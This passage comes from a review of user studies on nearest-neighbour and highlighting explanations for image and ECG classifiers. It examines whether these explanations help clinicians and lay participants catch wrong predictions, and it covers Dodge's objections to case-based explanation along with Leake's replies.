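The 14 participants, with four errors each, accepted about 41 of 56 wrong predictions when they saw highlights and about 27 of 56 when they saw neighbours. The difference is large, but the group was small and varied a lot, and Suresh and colleagues report no significance test. The neighbour display also defined the prediction differently, as the most common label among the 50 neighbours. The bar chart of labels could have made people cautious even if they learned nothing from the individual traces.

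In the recorded sessions, all 14 clinicians gave the prediction less weight when the neighbours' overlaid traces varied a lot. Often they asked for more information about the signal or the patient rather than rejecting the prediction outright. Eight also worked out what the disagreement between neighbours was about. When the neighbours were split between normal and supraventricular ectopic beats, one clinician overlaid each group in turn. The normal beats had a P wave, a small bump before the main spike, and the others seemed not to, so the clinician could then look for a P wave in the selected beat.

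For another beat, most of the neighbours were normal. A participant noticed that the supraventricular ectopic neighbours resembled the beat more closely, because they also lacked a P wave, and correctly rejected the majority class. A display limited to the predicted class would have hidden those neighbours. Some mixtures of classes didn't worry participants. One expected to see ventricular ectopic beats near a fusion beat, which combines a ventricular ectopic beat with a normal one. Another participant couldn't decide on a class when the neighbours were split, and would have ordered further tests.

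With the highlights, by contrast, seven participants first leaned towards the correct class and then persuaded themselves to accept the wrong prediction. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the machine had labelled it normal, and found features to justify that label.

Examples can also make a model's mistakes seem more correct. Kenny, Ford and colleagues published studies in 2021 on the effects of nearest examples and error rates. According to Gates and colleagues, 184 people took part, and the examples mainly affected how they thought about misclassifications. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes this as a change in how correct the misclassifications seemed, which does not necessarily make them easier to spot.

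The 2023 study tested whether it helps to mark the important part of the image. Its 163 participants saw 24 ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified and eight that it had labelled correctly. Each came with its nearest training example, which Kenny and colleagues found with the twin-system method. For half of the misclassified photographs, boxes marked the most important region and the matching region in the example. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5.

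The boxes made a difference only for ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of photographs, the average rating for these images was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting calibrates people's judgement of ambiguous classifications, but that the example alone does not.

This only weakly supports that conclusion. Kenny and colleagues separated out the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings, and the effect appeared in only one set of 12. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Everyone saw examples, so the study can't show what the examples contributed. The boxes also raised the ratings of labels that are wrong according to ImageNet. This is better calibration only if "lemon" is a partly correct label for a pie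 with lemons on it, as it arguably is.

### Neighbours against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran a larger comparison in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 people an image, the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Half the participants judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds. Some saw only the image, label and score, while others also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap marked the most noticeable object without using the classifier.

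| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown the neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On dogs, they did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because Nguyen and colleagues included images altered to fool the network. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

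Before each question, everyone, including the group without explanations, saw three random training images of the predicted class. The 3.6-point gain on ImageNet is therefore the benefit of showing the nearest images in addition to random ones, and it probably understates the benefit of having examples at all.

Neighbours can expose an error, as in one ImageNet case where the network labelled a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird, as a lorikeet. The search covered only the predicted class, and even the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so people could see the mismatch. When the network mislabelled a dog's breed, the nearest images of the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the photograph, and people who didn't know the breeds tended to accept the label.

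### Deciding better with the model's help

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people and the network would do together in ordinary use. They left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. The network alone, which accepted its own label whenever its confidence passed a threshold, made the right decision for 81.14% of the dog photographs. People who saw the confidence score, with or without a heatmap, did worse. People who saw neighbours did slightly better than the network, at 82.88%. On ImageNet, people who saw confidence scores were right 84.79% of the time. Neighbours raised that by about 4 points, roughly as much as the best heatmap did.

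The neighbours lowered accuracy on dogs in one analysis and raised it in the other. The network labels about 71% of ordinary dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, so anything that makes people accept more labels will help with those photographs, but it will do harm when two thirds of the labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept more labels, so part of the gain may come from people agreeing more often rather than judging better.

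Van der Waa and colleagues found that neither rules nor examples improved people's decisions compared with no explanation. Both seemed to lead people to follow the system's advice even when it was incorrect.

### Doctors and medical images

Recent medical studies show a similar gap between how much clinicians like explanations and how safely they use them. Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025, and 23 of the 51 they included are from that year. The table covers only studies that measured an outcome directly.

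| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A positive result for trust means only that trust rose, which is harmful if the prediction is wrong. In one study, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. Only six studies measured safety directly. The two with good results used displays designed to discourage people from accepting wrong predictions, for example by giving contrasting explanations. The evidence is also fragile because the median study had ten clinicians and about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

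Ud Din and colleagues are fairly positive about example-based methods, which they associate with better ratings and performance. In one study, diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the methods they list are counterfactuals, influence functions and prototype methods, so their conclusion doesn't directly apply to nearest neighbours. One of the prototype studies had mixed results, because the explanations raised doctors' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

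Much of the benefit in such studies may come from the prediction itself. In another of the reviewed studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. A trial that shows people neighbours also needs a condition with only the prediction, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the prediction.

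The type of explanation can matter too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who score sleep recordings, reports that Prinster and colleagues (2024) found explanations of features in the particular image made radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than prototypes did. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking them which explanation helped would not have revealed it.

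*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about written, visual and combined explanations. The physicians gave the best ratings to a report combined with a box around the relevant area. Across all the methods tested, half of them trusted false diagnoses.

### Similarities that only the viewer sees

As with the red, round examples described earlier, a viewer may assume the model used whichever shared feature she would have used herself. Ten participants in the ECG study named clinical features shared by the neighbours, such as a depression in the signal or a T wave. One said that an elevation was "making it think ventricular". Suresh and colleagues count this as a success because the doctors could reason in familiar terms. But a shared feature is only a possible explanation until someone uses the editor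 to change it and checks whether the output changes.

In an example from Kenny and colleagues, a network labels a photograph of a zebra "fence". Their method highlights blue background and grassy fields, whereas anyone who saw the photograph beside some fences would probably wrongly blame the stripes. The method searches the zebra's 50 nearest neighbours for regions that resemble the important regions of the photograph and also matter to that neighbour's own classification.

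To check whether the highlighted regions matter, they covered them in the training images, trained the network further and measured its accuracy on test images. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell to 45.86%, compared with 61.55% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, accuracy was 65.68% with the highlighted regions covered and 68.41% with random regions covered, so highlighting is a much weaker guide to what the network needs on that dataset.

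Viewers who know the subject have a better chance of catching a false similarity. This probably explains why neighbours helped with everyday ImageNet objects but not with dog breeds. In the ECG study, medical students often couldn't think of anything to test with the editor and said that someone more experienced might. Knowledge of machine learning seems to matter less. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers, and the six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, almost the same as the public. The five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%.

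However, experience doesn't always increase the benefit. Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians gained the most from AI explanations and experts gained nothing significant. The two findings are compatible if examples help people who know enough to judge the comparison but not enough to be right without it. This is a conjecture, since no study here tested the same examples on people across the whole range of experience.

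Clinical training doesn't provide knowledge of the dataset. When the ECG neighbours looked nothing like the selected beat, it didn't occur to the participants that the training data might contain too few similar beats. Supraventricular ectopic beats made up only 2.7% of the training data. The participants easily understood the problem when the researchers explained it after the study, which is another reason to show class frequencies in the display.

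### Dodge's four objections

Dodge argues against case-based explanation partly on the basis of the fairness studies, which he takes to show that people dislike it. Leake replies that car insurance is an unfair test because accidents depend heavily on chance. One driver's accident is weak evidence of a similar driver's risk, so people are right to be sceptical. He expects cases to work better for something like house prices, which depend less on chance. The favourable ratings in the alcohol studies fit his view, but Gates, Leake and their colleagues were explaining a system that actually decided from past cases. The ratings therefore don't show whether people would like neighbours as an explanation of a neural network, and liking is the least important of the four outcomes.

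Dodge also argues that distance is a weak basis for comparing cases. A distance that makes no difference far from a class boundary may change the label near one. The data may also omit important features, such as how much an insured driver drinks. Leake answers that researchers have found good features in many fields and that a system can explain its similarity measure as well as its result. Showing neighbours from every class partly addresses the boundary problem, because a mixed list is a sign that the boundary may be near.

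Missing features are harder to deal with. In the ECG study, the people who labelled each beat in the training data had also seen the beats before and after it, which the network had not. Some neighbours therefore looked alike but had different labels, and the participants could not have learned why from any measure of similarity between single beats.

His third objection is that people learn more from other explanations. Nearby cases relate the instance to the training data but leave out the decision boundary, so he considers them weak evidence for the strong claim that the system is fit for its purpose. He prefers visual methods, including saliency maps. Leake's earlier point that some people only want to trust an answer, not the whole system, applies here too.

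The experiments don't support Dodge's preference for saliency maps, since neighbours did better than GradCAM on ImageNet and better than highlighted features on heartbeats. His case for sensitivity explanations is stronger, because people thought them fairer and they address the decision boundary directly. They also combine well with examples, as when a doctor stretches a heartbeat and watches the class of its neighbours change.

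Finally, Dodge calls the method restrictive because of the access and privacy problems described earlier. Leake agrees that privacy has received too little research, but he points out that other explanations have drawbacks too, such as revealing what a company's model has learned. The experiments with photographs and heartbeats avoided the problem by using public datasets. A hospital could avoid it by collecting scans from patients who consent to their use, although the collection might include few examples of the rare conditions for which doctors most need a comparison.
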